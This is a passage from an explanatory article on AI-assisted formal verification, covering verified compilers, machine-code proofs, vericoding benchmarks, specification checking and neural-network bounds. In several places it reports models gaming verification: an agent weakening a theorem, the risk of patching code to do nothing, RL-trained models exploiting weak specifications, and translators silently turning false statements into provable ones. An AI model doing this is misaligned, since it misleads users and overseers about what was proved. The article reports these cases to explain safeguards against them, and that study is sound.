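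An agent could reopen a frozen statement only by proving it false. Failing to find a proof was not enough. In one case, a faulty conversion between number formats turned 1.0 into 0. In another, a theorem had lost two assumptions during translation. Agents proved counterexamples in both cases, and the project corrected the definition and the statement.

Review and repair used about 59% of the recorded tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). The expert sent 1,071 messages, only three of which gave technical direction. The review was still incomplete after its last round, with no accepted result for 25 of the project's 166 parts, but the expert decided to continue.

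The researchers also ran the new compiler and the original on the same programs. For more than 18,800 programs, the intermediate code was identical at all nine stages compared. When the researchers deliberately introduced errors into the Lean version, the comparison found every one. However, these tests run only the compiler, not the semantics in its theorem. If the Lean semantics of C wrongly treated more programs as undefined, the theorem would cover fewer programs and every test would still pass.

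### Generating the specification from the original

A translation can be checked against its original, which can be more reliable than review. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean*, from February 2026, is a Lean translation of all 1,276 statements in the textbook *Logical Foundations*, which uses Rocq. For each statement, a tool generates the theorem that a correct translation must satisfy. An agent writes the Lean version, another tool imports it into Rocq, and the agent proves in Rocq that the two versions correspond.

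The tool requires a statement and its translation to be logically equivalent and their parts to correspond. Equivalence alone would be too weak, because all true statements are equivalent, and the proposition True would count as a translation of "my C++ compiler is correct". Requiring the parts to correspond should have ruled out the 1,091 empty statements in the CompCert project. The tool also rejects proofs with unsupported assumptions.

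Models translated 1,237 statements on their own. Six others were too hard for them and blocked the remaining 33. After a person spent about 15 hours on those six, the models finished the rest. People had to review the general rule for a correct translation, but not a separate specification for each statement. A new compiler such as Axon has no original to compare it with, so somebody still has to read its semantics.

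### Agents that extend a verified compiler

Once a compiler has a proof, agents can try to improve the compiler without changing the theorem. Wang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra 24 active hours to make compiled programs faster, once with the Lean version of CompCert and once with the Rocq original. On 29 test programs, the improved Lean version cut running time by 11.7% relative to the original CompCert, and the improved Rocq version cut it by 2.3%. The Lean version took about twice as long to compile programs and had already gained a small advantage before the experiment began. The experiment included only one attempt per proof assistant, so it can't show how much of the difference is due to Lean.

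Without human help, Astra chose three new optimisations, wrote them in Lean and proved them correct. Two of them, including loop unrolling, copy pieces of code so that the compiler can simplify each copy separately. These two share a proof that holds whichever pieces the compiler copies, so an agent can change the rule for choosing the pieces without proving anything new.

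## Proving properties of compiled machine code

With a verified compiler, properties proved of the source code also hold for the binary, the file of machine instructions that the processor runs. One can also prove properties of the binary directly. Such a proof needs no semantics of C or Rust, and a compiler bug can't invalidate it, because it is about whatever code the compiler produced. If the compiler has deleted an overflow check, as in the function `next`, the proof has to succeed without that check.

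One model of the processor also works for every language that compiles to it, as Keles (2026) points out in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*. It covers hand-written assembly too, and Mazzucato, Mohamed and colleagues name cryptography as a field that relies on verification at this level in *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code*. But a binary has no types, variable names or "while" loops to organise a proof around, and recompiling can produce a different binary, which needs a new proof.

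A researcher writing for the security firm zkSecurity uses Claude Code to write RISC-V assembly along with Lean proofs, following a 2013 paper that describes how to do this in Rocq. The researcher had known about the paper for about ten years but had thought the proofs would take too much manual work. Even source code was slow to verify by hand. According to *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026), the seL4 operating-system kernel took about two person-years to build and twenty to verify.

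### A proof about five instructions

RISC-V is an open instruction set, a published list of instructions that any manufacturer's processors may implement. The following RISC-V loop reads an input of n bytes, one byte at a time. Register a0 holds the address p of the first byte, a1 holds the position i, which starts at 0, and a2 holds n:

```
100   bgeu a1, a2, 120    if i ≥ n, go to 120
104   add  a3, a0, a1     a3 := p + i
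108   lbu  a4, 0(a3)      a4 := the byte at address a3
112   addi a1, a1, 1      i := i + 1
116   j    100            go to 100
120   ...
```

The first task is to model the processor. Its state consists of the registers R, the memory M and the program counter pc, which holds the address of the next instruction. Each instruction gets a small-step rule. Three of them are:

```
add rd, rs, rt   (R, M, pc) → (R[rd ↦ (R(rs) + R(rt)) mod 2⁶⁴], M, pc + 4)

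bgeu rs, rt, t   (R, M, pc) → (R, M, t)         if R(rs) ≥ R(rt)
                 (R, M, pc) → (R, M, pc + 4)    otherwise

lbu rd, 0(rs)    (R, M, pc) → (R[rd ↦ M(R(rs))], M, pc + 4)
                              if the process may read address R(rs)
                 (R, M, pc) → crash             otherwise
```

The model also needs rules for system calls, through which a program obtains input and memory from the operating system. When a program requests 100 bytes of input, Linux may deliver all 100, deliver fewer or return an error. The rule for this call has to allow all of these results.

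The next step is to state the property to prove, for example that this loop reaches address 120 without crashing if the process has permission to read the n bytes starting at p.

Symbolic execution then follows the instructions with letters in the registers instead of numbers. There are two paths from address 100. If i ≥ n, the program goes to 120. If i < n, it reads address p + i, which lies inside the input, and returns to 100 with i + 1 in place of i. Following the loop pass by pass would never cover every n, so the proof needs an invariant. The invariant is that a0 and a2 still hold p and n, that i ≤ n, and that the n bytes are still readable. Each pass reduces n − i by 1, so the loop ends. The sum i + 1 can't wrap round to 0, because i is less than n.

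Finally, the kernel of a proof assistant checks the whole argument.

If the loop stopped only when i > n, its last pass would read address p + n, one byte past the input, and the proof would fail at the load. The program might still run without crashing, because that byte often belongs to the same process. A theorem that a program never crashes therefore doesn't rule out all bad memory accesses, unless something makes those accesses crash the program.

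### Where the model of the processor comes from

Processor manufacturers describe instructions in their manuals using a mixture of prose and pseudocode. Sail is a language for writing these descriptions formally. According to the Ethereum Foundation, the Golden Model Task Group maintains the Sail model of RISC-V, and a tool can translate that model into Lean. Anyone who uses the translation has to trust the tool as well as the model. Researchers translated ARM's own machine-readable description of its processors into Sail.

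The result of an integer division can depend on the processor. All three instruction sets in this section give −3 for −7 / 2, but for 7 / 0, RISC-V gives −1, 64-bit ARM gives 0, and x86 raises an exception that normally ends the process. A program that divides without checking for a zero divisor might therefore be proved not to crash on RISC-V and still crash on an x86 laptop.

A processor model needs the same kind of testing as a semantics of C. Sail's tools can generate an emulator from a model, and the emulator can run an instruction set's test programs or even boot an operating system. To test a single instruction, testers fill the registers with random and extreme values, execute the instruction on a real chip and in the emulator, and compare every register, flag and byte of memory. If the manual permits several results, the model has to allow all of them, even though the chip being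 tested may produce only one.

A model like the one above omits some things, such as running times, so it can't show that an attacker learns nothing about a key by timing the program. The usual proof compares two runs with different secrets. An ordinary Hoare triple can't express this comparison because it describes a single run, so Mazzucato and colleagues use a relational version of Hoare's logic.

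Keles accepts that a processor is probably easier to model than a high-level language, but argues that the trusted part is still huge. It includes a model of how Linux runs a process, and that model also needs validation.

### No-crash proofs for 123 libraries

Fuzzing tests a program by running it on vast numbers of random inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project fuzzes open-source libraries. Each library has one or more fuzz harnesses, short functions that pass a string of bytes to the library. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, the company behind *lf-lean*, in which Claude replaced such tests with proofs about all inputs up to a certain size.

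The pipeline Lim and colleagues describe compiles a library and its harness into a single RISC-V program with two sanitizers, which are compiler options that insert checks into the code. AddressSanitizer stops the program at invalid memory accesses, and UndefinedBehaviorSanitizer stops it at errors such as signed overflow. An out-of-bounds read like the one at p + n can then crash the program even if the processor would have allowed it.

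The pipeline then generates the theorem from the program, so nobody writes a specification by hand. The theorem states that for every input smaller than 64 MB, the program ends normally, without a memory error or a failed assertion. It covers every operating system response and memory layout that the model allows. Claude writes the proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it.

If Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, and the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program. Claude could easily cheat by patching the program to do nothing, since such a program never crashes. The project therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch.

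The project completed proofs for 239 harnesses from 123 libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026). OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts a typical proof at 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Lim and colleagues list the number of tokens needed to generate proofs among the things that must still come down before verification can be routine.

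The work uncovered hundreds of bugs, and Anthropic says some had gone undetected for years. The bugs OpenNET lists include a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat. Other bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to generate.

Some harnesses check for more than crashes. A harness for a compression library may compress its input, decompress the result and fail if the two differ, so a proof that the harness never fails also proves that decompression restores the original input. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's zlib code conforms to the published standard for the format, which is a much stronger property than not crashing.

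### What a fuzz harness leaves out

Lim and colleagues, whose group at the National University of Singapore has developed fuzzing tools for a decade, object that a fuzz harness makes a poor specification. It usually calls a few functions of the library in one fixed order. They illustrate the problem with a small library of their own that reads data in chunks. In simplified form, its read function is:

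```
if len > cap then len := cap;
copy len bytes, starting at position pos;
pos := pos + len
```

Here cap is the total length of the data and pos is the number of bytes already read. The bug is in the first line, which should limit len to cap − pos, the number of bytes left. If the data is 64 bytes long and a program reads 40 bytes twice, the second copy starts at position 40 and runs 16 bytes past the end.

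The harness for this library opens the data, reads from it once and closes it. At that read, pos is 0, so cap and cap − pos are equal and the bug has no effect. The no-crash theorem holds for the harness, but a program that uses the library as intended can still trigger the bug.

Lim and colleagues measured how much real harnesses leave out in 29 of the 32 libraries whose proofs are public. On average, 22.1% of a library's functions appeared in its harness. The figure was 58% for the compression library zlib and 6.5% for cJSON, which reads and writes JSON data. These figures may overstate coverage, because a function counts as covered if it appears once, whatever its arguments.

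Their alternative is a verification harness, which treats the input bytes as a list of instructions for calling the library. One byte might select "open", "read" or "close", and the next might give the length. The harness skips calls that break the library's rules, such as reading before opening. A proof for all inputs would then cover every legal sequence of calls that fits within the input limit. AI agents extracted the rules from code and documentation and wrote the harnesses, which mention 89.3% of the functions on average. The researchers also found new bugs by using the harnesses for ordinary fuzzing.

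So far the harnesses have no proofs and are offered as challenges for others. The position and other data persist from call to call, so a proof needs an invariant for everything the library might hold in memory. In the example, the crucial fact is that pos never exceeds cap. People also have to check the harness itself, because a rule that wrongly forbids a legal call would hide bugs again. Lim and colleagues left out OpenSSL and Mbed TLS, which have more than 2,000 functions each, because nobody could properly review a harness of that size.

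### Signal's encryption

A messaging program could be proved never to crash and still send every message unencrypted. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) went further and proved security properties of libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol used by the messaging app Signal. They worked on code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM instruction set that most phones use.

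The protocol has two parts. In the PQXDH handshake, two devices agree on a secret key, and the Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as messages go back and forth. The proofs establish four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker can't learn the key that the devices agree on.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from someone does come from them.
- Forward secrecy: an attacker who steals the current keys can't read earlier messages.
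- Post-compromise security: after a theft of keys, later messages become secret again once the devices have exchanged new key material.

Two kinds of proof support them. A symbolic proof assumes that encryption is perfect, so an attacker without the key learns nothing from an encrypted message. A computational proof allows the attacker to run any efficient algorithm and shows that the attack is very unlikely to succeed if the basic cryptographic operations are as hard to break as experts believe. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the computational proofs cover attackers with ordinary computers, while a symbolic proof covers the secrecy of the handshake against a future quantum computer.

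An agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance. Other agents then searched for proofs on their own, and the system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification. This kept agents from succeeding by weakening the theorem, which the agent in the CertiRocq project had done. The work took four weeks and produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

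The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and AArch64 semantics that people have to trust. That is a small fraction of the whole, but far more than the about 700 lines in Axon's source semantics and machine model combined.

To test the specifications, the team put two historical bugs back into test versions of the program. Each bug led to a machine-checked proof that the program violated a symbolic security theorem. These proofs are better evidence than a failed search for a proof, which could just mean that the agents weren't good enough. They show that the symbolic specifications are strong enough to exclude these two bugs, both of which were already known. They are weaker evidence about the computational specifications.

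The proofs cover a small command-line program, linked with libsignal, that sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. They don't cover key generation or the rest of the library. Chaudhuri and colleagues call them the first to connect a protocol's security to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation. Nasrabadi (2025) had already presented CryptoBap, a framework for verifying protocol implementations in ARM and RISC-V machine code, so the claim depends on the code being unmodified and the implementation being widely used.

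### A whole process on x86

Most laptops and servers use x86 processors, and most Linux programs on them use the C library glibc. Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V and the simpler library musl. Leip (2026) reports in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* that before a C program's main function begins, glibc on x86 typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl on RISC-V.

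During this start-up, glibc calls `strcmp`, which compares two strings. The musl version has 14 instructions, four of them branches. glibc has several versions and selects one based on the processor. The one in Leip's proof has 316 instructions, 45 of them jumps, and uses vector instructions to handle many bytes at once.

The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 started work in mid-September 2026 and published a preview of their Lean model and first proofs on 30 October. One proof covers a program's execution from when Linux loads it, through start-up, memory allocation, input and output, to its exit. Leip believes it is the first published proof of this kind for x86 and glibc.

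The theorem states that every run that reaches the main function ends in a specified way. It allows a run to crash or get stuck during start-up, but still limits what the program can do before then, such as what it may print. Leip assumes that the processor matches the one in the team's virtual machine, that Linux never refuses a request for memory, and that nothing outside the process interferes with it. On a different processor, glibc could choose another version of `strcmp`, which the proof doesn't cover.

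### What users of an ordinary build can conclude

Keles recommends that people stop calling software "formally verified" and name the properties they proved and the program they proved them about. For these three projects, that gives:

| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code | Zellic and V12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Normal exit on every input under 64 MB | Secrecy and authentication of messages | Specified ending for every run that reaches main |
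| Program | 239 fuzz harnesses with their libraries | Command-line program linked with libsignal | One program linked with glibc |
| Machine | RISC-V, single thread | AArch64 | 64-bit x86, single thread, one processor type |
| Further assumptions | None about the size of memory or its layout beyond the Linux model | Strength of the basic cryptography | Memory always granted, no outside interference |

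Someone who installs one of the 123 libraries on a laptop gets a different binary, without the sanitizers and probably with glibc, and no theorem covers that binary. The proof is still good evidence about the source code, because it shows that the calls in the harness trigger none of the errors that the sanitizers detect. If the laptop's compiler and C library are correct and the installed version includes the project's patches, the same calls will probably be safe there too. This inference is weaker for libraries that contain separate code for x86, and it doesn't extend to functions the harness never calls.

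Signal's users run code somewhat closer to the proved program, since most phones have AArch64 processors. But the app is a much larger binary, and the compiler may translate the same libsignal functions differently in it. The app could also leak messages through code that has nothing to do with encryption. Zellic's proof doesn't yet guarantee anything for users of other programs, but it suggests that proofs about ordinary x86 programs are feasible.

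The full guarantee holds only if the user runs the exact binary described in the theorem, on a machine and operating system that behave as the model requires. Developers could help users confirm that they have the right binary by distributing it with its proof and a cryptographic hash, a short value computed from the file that changes if anyone alters it.

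## Having a language model write a program with its specification and proof

The machine-code proofs in the previous section are about programs that people had already written, but a language model can also write a new program together with its proof. *A Benchmark for Vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg et al., 2025) calls this vericoding, in contrast to "vibe coding", where the user describes a program in words and gets code without guarantees. Someone still has to make sure that the specification states what the user wanted.

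### The loop

Suppose the requirement is to return the largest number in a list. A finished answer in Dafny looks like this:

```
method Max(nums: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires |nums| > 0
  ensures m in nums
  ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |nums| ==> nums[i] <= m
{
  m := nums[0];
  var k := 1;
  while k < |nums|
    invariant 1 <= k <= |nums|
    invariant m in nums
    invariant forall i :: 0 <= i < k ==> nums[i] <= m
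  {
    if nums[k] > m { m := nums[k]; }
    k := k + 1;
  }
}
```

Under this specification, the list must not be empty (|nums| is its length), the result must be in the list, and no element may be larger than the result.

Models often need several attempts. If the model leaves out the second invariant, Dafny can't prove that m is in the list after the loop, so it reports that the first postcondition might not hold. A script sends the error message back to the model, which adds the invariant and tries again. The script stops when Dafny accepts the program or the attempts run out. Bursuc and colleagues allowed five attempts for most tasks.

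The model could also remove the error by deleting the postcondition. To prevent this, Bursuc and colleagues have the model fill in only the marked gaps in a file, and the script inserts its text into the original, leaving the specification unchanged. The script also rejects known ways to bypass the checker, such as Lean's `sorry` or the statement `assume(false)`, which makes anything provable. When the model also writes the specification, it has to finish the specification first. The prompts in *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) then instruct it to leave the specification unchanged and edit only the code, the loop annotations and the helper proofs.

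### Dafny, Verus and Lean as targets

The choice of programming language affects what the model has to prove. For example, a function might return x + x, with the specification that the result equals 2 × x.

In Dafny, x can be an `int`, which is an unbounded integer in both the code and the specification. The solver proves the postcondition without help.

Verus verifies Rust, whose ordinary integers have a fixed size. Its specifications use an unbounded integer type that exists only in ghost code, which the compiler leaves out. If x is a signed 32-bit integer, Verus rejects a function that computes x + x because the sum might overflow. The function needs a precondition that x lies between −1,073,741,824 and 1,073,741,823. A model writing Verus code has to keep track of both kinds of integer and prove that no calculation overflows.

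In Lean, x can again be unbounded, but the specification is usually a separate theorem about the function, and the model has to write the proof. One command for linear arithmetic is enough for this example, but for a recursive function the model typically has to find an induction and several lemmas. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) describes the general trade-off, which is that automation makes proofs quicker to write but limits what they can express.

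### What models have achieved

Bursuc and colleagues gave nine models formal specifications, without natural-language descriptions, and asked for code and proofs. Counting a task as solved if at least one model succeeded, the models solved 82.2% of the Dafny tasks, 44.2% of the Verus tasks and 26.8% of the Lean tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 had the highest individual score in Dafny (67.5%), and GPT-5 had the highest in Verus (30.9%) and Lean (17.9%). They suggest that overflow and the two kinds of type made Verus harder, and that models had learned Lean mainly from mathematics. The set of tasks differed somewhat between languages, and a Verus version may require more than the Dafny original, so scores in the three languages are not directly comparable.

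The Lean figure was soon out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, Yao (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 of the Lean specifications. The model solved 24.6% of them in the original set-up with its reasoning mode off. Yao then let it reason before answering, keep its earlier attempts in the conversation and search Lean's mathematical library. With these changes, it solved 60.3% using ten calls per task and 95.0% using fifty. Much of the difficulty in 2025 therefore came from how researchers ran the models, although Yao changed several things at once and can't say which mattered most.

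In these experiments, the model received the specification. Other benchmarks also ask for one. They include *VERINA*, CLEVER, VeriContest and *VeriBench*:

| Benchmark | Language | The model receives | The model has to write |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Lean | A description in words | Code, a specification and a proof, tested separately and together |
| CLEVER | Lean | A description in words, then a reference specification | A specification equivalent to the reference, code that meets the reference, and proofs of both |
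| VeriContest | Rust with Verus | A programming problem in words | A specification, code and a proof |
| VeriBench | Lean | A Python function or its documentation | Code, unit tests, theorems and proofs |

OpenAI's o3, the best model in VERINA's original evaluation, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the benchmark's 189 tasks and sound and complete specifications for 52.3%, but its proofs succeeded on only 4.9%. In Yao's ten-call experiment, GPT-5.4 wrote code and a valid proof for 60.3% of the same tasks, though it started from the formal specifications.

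CLEVER has 161 problems, and its original evaluation recorded one complete success. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), first circulated as *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, raised this to 59 with Claude Opus 4.6. The agents rarely had trouble with the proofs. Their specifications usually failed because they didn't match the human-written reference, and in 80 of the 161 problems the reference was arguably at fault. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all 80 findings. Defects in other parts of the benchmark made four problems infeasible. Two of these depend on open conjectures, one of them about the Collatz sequence.

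Sosso and colleagues also let each agent prove its code against its own specification. Claude succeeded on 151 of the 157 feasible problems, counting only specifications that were a reasonable reading of the description. This figure is less reliable than the 59 because Claude itself judged which specifications were reasonable, though the researchers inspected its judgments.

Scores on VeriContest are much lower. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) cite 5.51% for GPT-5.5 and 1.88% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of 687 problems. Their own system, VCG, reached 7.79% with Opus 4.7, but the comparison isn't even because VCG could repair its programs after errors. To succeed, a model needs a precondition equivalent to the reference, a postcondition that passes tests, correct code and a valid proof.

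VeriBench's inputs are Python programs. One of them, which *POLCA* (2026) reproduces, squares a natural number and raises an error for −1 or 3.14. Even this short program involves a choice of specification. If the Lean function takes a natural number, its type excludes both −1 and 3.14, so nothing in Lean corresponds to the Python error. If it takes any integer, the specification must define the result for −1.

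Most tasks in these benchmarks are single functions. Larger projects, such as the compression library lean-zip, come up in the section "Judging what a claim of verification covers".

### Three specifications for the maximum of a list

Lim and colleagues, who criticised fuzz harnesses as specifications, argue that the bottleneck has moved from how to prove to what to prove. The `Max` method shows why. Suppose its body is only m := 0, and consider three possible postconditions:

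| Postcondition | Does Dafny accept m := 0? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| m ≥ 0 | Yes |
| m is in the list, and no element is larger | No |

Without a postcondition, Dafny still checks that the method ends and never reads outside the list, but m := 0 passes both checks. Vempaty and colleagues give the second postcondition as an example of a weak one. It allows the result 0 for the list [5, 3, 7]. It is also too strong, because it rules out −1, the correct result for [−3, −1].

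Both halves of the third postcondition are necessary. If the result only had to be in the list, a program could return the first element, which is 5 for [5, 3, 7]. If it only had to be at least as large as every element, a program could return the sum of the absolute values, which is 15.

A small mistake can also make a specification impossible to satisfy. The second "ensures" line of `Max` states that if i is a position in the list, then nums[i] ≤ m. With "and" in place of "if … then", it would require every integer to be a position in the list, which no program could satisfy. Fifteen of CLEVER's faulty references contain this kind of mistake. Checking equivalence with a reference doesn't always expose it, because any two specifications that no program can meet are equivalent in CLEVER's sense. Claude proved two such equivalences.

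### How often a proof establishes too little

Vempaty and colleagues measured how much accepted proofs establish. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to reproduce an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny and a compiler translates it into Python, and they ran it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but only 1.9% of the accepted programs had a postcondition that referred to a predicate or function in a separate specification.

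The prompt largely explains this, since its example method has no postcondition. The example includes test cases, but Dafny assumes their expected results during verification and checks them only when the program runs. Most of the programs were probably correct, since 92.6% passed HumanEval's basic tests, but their proofs didn't establish that.

The 1.9% understates the number of useful proofs. As Vempaty and colleagues point out, their check rejects a meaningful postcondition written directly in the method, such as r == 2 * x, and accepts a named predicate that is always true. They also tested only one model and can't separate the effect of the prompt from other causes. A more reliable figure is that 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, so Dafny proved nothing about their results, even if every postcondition in the other 5.3% was meaningful.

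VCG is stricter because every part of a program must have a postcondition that refers to the separate specification. Vempaty and colleagues ran it on two sets of problems in Rust. Of the fully verified programs, 11.5% failed hidden tests on the first set and 14.8% on the second, which came from VeriContest. Such a failure could come from a weak specification or from an error in the translation from Dafny to Rust, in the test software or in the tests.

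On VeriContest, 1,316 of VCG's programs had both a valid proof and correct results on the tests, but only 535 of them (40.7%) also passed the benchmark's checks on the precondition and postcondition. For most of the others, the code was probably correct but the specification was not.

Bursuc and colleagues inspected a small random sample of successful solutions and judged about 9% of the specifications to be too weak and another 15% to be poor translations from another language. Tan trained models by rewarding them for every program that Dafny accepted. The average reward rose from 2.2% to 58.1%, partly because the models learned to exploit weak specifications instead of solving the problems. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the models revise their answers, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

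### Translating a false statement into a true one

A model that translates prose into formal statements may silently correct errors in the prose. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by slightly altering steps in correct mathematical arguments to make those steps false. A faithful translation of a false step is a false formal statement, so if a prover finds a proof of the translation, the translator must have changed the meaning.

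One step assumed that 3^x = 5 and reached a conclusion containing the number 45, perhaps that 3^(x+2) = 9 × 5 = 45. The researchers made the step false by replacing 45 with 51. The translation model Kimina correctly made x a real number when it translated the original step, but made x a natural number when it translated the false one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so any conclusion follows, including the wrong one, as with a contradictory precondition.

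All four specialised translation models often made such silent corrections, and the ones that handled correct steps best made these corrections most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made them less often. Cornish and colleagues suspect that training a model to produce provable statements encourages it to repair errors. The same behaviour would be harmful in vericoding if a user gave a contradictory requirement and the model replaced it with a provable one without telling them.

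The test can prove that a translation is unfaithful, but passing it is only weak evidence that the translation is faithful. For example, a translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

### Asking only for the specification

Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, isolated this part of the task. They gave models 581 problems from Codeforces, a site for programming competitions, and asked for a precondition and a postcondition in Verus, but no program. They illustrate the possible faults with a search for the leftmost position of a number k in a sorted array, where the answer is −1 if k doesn't occur:

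| Fault | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|
| The precondition requires every element to be larger than the one before | It rejects the valid input [10, 20, 20, 20, 30] |
| The precondition checks only the length | It accepts the unsorted input [3, 2, 3] |
| The postcondition doesn't allow −1 | It rejects the correct answer for k = 24 in the first array |
| The postcondition allows any position that holds k | It accepts position 3 for k = 20, though the leftmost is position 1 |

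The benchmark tests every specification in all four ways. Many of the tests come from "hacks", inputs that competitors devise to break one another's programs, so they often target cases that are easy to overlook. A specification counts as correct only if it passes every test. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote correct specifications for 77.8% of the problems, GPT-5.3-Codex for 57.8% and Claude Opus 4.6 for 51.1%. Three models with downloadable weights scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, but many of their specifications didn't compile, so their scores partly reflect unfamiliarity with Verus.

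Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python solution for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. A program has to produce one acceptable answer for each valid input, whereas a specification also has to exclude every invalid input and every wrong answer. Tests that used only valid inputs and correct answers would have missed many of the faults, and GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored about 77% on them.

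### Checking a specification

Programmers can use the same tests outside a benchmark by compiling the postcondition into a function that returns true or false, then running it on correct and incorrect outputs. For `Max` and the list [5, 3, 7], the function should accept 7 and reject 0, 5 and 8. It will wrongly accept 0 if the postcondition is only m ≥ 0, 5 if it only requires the result to be in the list, and 8 if it only requires the result to be at least as large as every element. A postcondition that is too strong might reject the correct output −1 for the list [−3, −1]. Verus specifications normally can't run, so Agarwal and colleagues extended a Verus feature that translates them into Rust.

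*VerusEval* (2026) notes that such tests cover only the cases somebody chose, and that comparing texts or asking a language model takes few resources but can't establish logical relations. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged 191 of its own specifications that had failed a test, it labelled 49 correct. A model's judgment is therefore a poor substitute for running the specification, though a model can still suggest cases to test.

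A second check changes the code instead of the output. *KaPilot* (2026), a system that writes specifications for the Rust verifier Kani, alters a function so that it should return different results. If the postconditions still hold, they are too weak. For example, reversing the comparison in `Max` makes it return the smallest element, so the proof should fail. In Dafny, however, the proof could fail just because the old invariants don't fit the new code. Testing the postcondition therefore requires either looking for new invariants or running the altered program and evaluating the postcondition on its output.

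Finding an input that satisfies the precondition, such as [5, 3, 7] for |nums| > 0, shows that the precondition isn't contradictory, but the postcondition may still be one that no program can meet. To rule that out, Sosso and colleagues suggest proving at least one program correct against the specification. If attempts to find such a proof keep failing, the specification is worth rereading. In *KVerus* (2026), an automated prover kept failing on one step of an operating system's locking protocol because the specification was incorrect.

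One also has to list the proof's assumptions. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) describes how a language model verified several Rust implementations of the same data structure in Verus. Some specifications were too weak, but `assume` statements and lemmas based on unverified functions hid the problem, and Verus still reported the code as verified.

Finally, a person should compare the specification with the original requirement, clause by clause, though CLEVER's 80 faulty references show that people make mistakes too. In 48 of them, the main problem was the way an idea was expressed in Lean, such as writing "and" for "if … then" or leaving out brackets. Tests catch many of these mistakes, but they can't settle what an ambiguous requirement means. In 13 further CLEVER problems, the reference was sound but the agents had chosen a different, equally defensible reading, most often about inputs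 at the edge of what the description covers. Similarly, "Return the largest number in a list" doesn't mention empty lists. `Max` forbids them, but returning a special value would fit the wording equally well, so whoever asked for the program has to decide.

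## Verifying a trained neural network

A trained neural network is a short program with many constants. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input vector x by a matrix W, adds a vector b and applies an activation function to every entry of the result. The most common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z):

```
layer(x) = ReLU(W × x + b)
```

Training sets the numbers in W and b. The network denotes the composition of its layers, and because it has no loops, its definition needs no fixed points.

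The requirement is usually much harder to write. Nobody has a formula that is true of exactly the images that show a stop sign, which is why people train networks to recognise them. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, give the simpler form that most queries take:

```
if x is in D_in, then f(x) is in D_out
```

This is a Hoare triple for the program y := f(x). D_in is typically a box, which gives each input a lower and an upper limit. In the best-known query, adversarial robustness, the box contains every image that differs from a given image by at most ε in each colour value, and D_out contains the outputs that lead to the same label as the given image. A proof of robustness doesn't show that the label is right, and it doesn't cover images outside the box.

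Requirements are easier to write when a network's inputs have a physical meaning. ACAS Xu, a standard test case, consists of 45 small networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The five inputs describe the positions and movements of the aircraft, so researchers could write ten requirements for the networks.

### Interval bounds

No verifier can try every point in a box one by one. Abstract interpretation instead runs the program on descriptions of sets of values. The simplest description is an interval [l, u], which stands for all numbers from l to u. Each operation gets a rule for intervals:

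```
[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c, b + d]
[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c]
ReLU([a, b])    = [ReLU(a), ReLU(b)]
```

A rule is sound if, whenever the inputs lie in their intervals, the true result lies in the computed interval. *TORCHLEAN* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) states this condition for a network's operations in general. If every rule satisfies it, induction over the operations shows that the bounds on the whole network are sound.

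Take the network y = ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), with both inputs in [0, 1]:

| Expression | Interval |
|---|---|
| x1 − x2 | [−1, 1] |
| x2 − x1 | [−1, 1] |
| ReLU(x1 − x2) | [0, 1] |
| ReLU(x2 − x1) | [0, 1] |
| y | [0, 2] |

The true maximum is 1, because y is the distance between x1 and x2. The two ReLU terms can't both be positive, but the intervals don't record how the terms depend on each other. The analysis therefore proves y ≤ 2 but fails to prove y ≤ 1.5, even though that bound also holds, so a failed proof is not evidence of a counterexample.

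The same method can also find simple loop invariants in ordinary programs, such as q ≥ 0 in the division program. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) warns that the method's approximations can lead to "stupid mistakes", but says it works well in practice.

### Tighter bounds

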